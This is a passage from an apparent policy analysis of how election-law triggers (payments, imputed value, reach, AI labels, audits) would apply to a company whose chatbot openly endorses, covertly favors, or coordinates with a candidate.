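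The risk of abuse is a strong objection to any rule that lets officials judge whether a chatbot is fair. It is a weaker objection to a rule that applies when a company has told its chatbot to favor a named candidate, because whether the company did so does not depend on the official's politics. An official could still investigate only hostile companies. Lawmakers could require a judge's approval before an agency demands unpublished instructions, and give courts the final decision on penalties. Those protections would slow investigations, perhaps until after the election, but they would also make it harder for a government to punish a company during the campaign for a chatbot's unwelcome answer.

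### The triggers compared

The table shows what each proposal would add to current federal law if the example company endorsed Jones openly in its chatbot, favored her secretly, or let her staff help write the chatbot's answers. In all three cases, the company buys no advertising and has enough users to meet any size requirement.

| Trigger | Open endorsement | Hidden tilt | Coordinated help |
|---|---|---|---|
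| Payment, defined more widely | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Perhaps a sworn statement about coordination, above $10,000 |
| Imputed value | A report at a realistic price | A report, if the company admits the tilt or someone discovers it | A report, and possibly a finding that the help is an illegal contribution |
| Number of people reached | A notice and a count | The same, if the company admits the tilt or someone discovers it | The same, and the campaign's name if the law requires it |
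| Use of a bot or AI | A label that tells users what they already know | The same label, with no mention of the company's preference | The same label, with no mention of the campaign |
| Standing records and audits | A record of when the endorsement began | The best chance of discovering the instruction | The instruction, and perhaps evidence of who helped write it |
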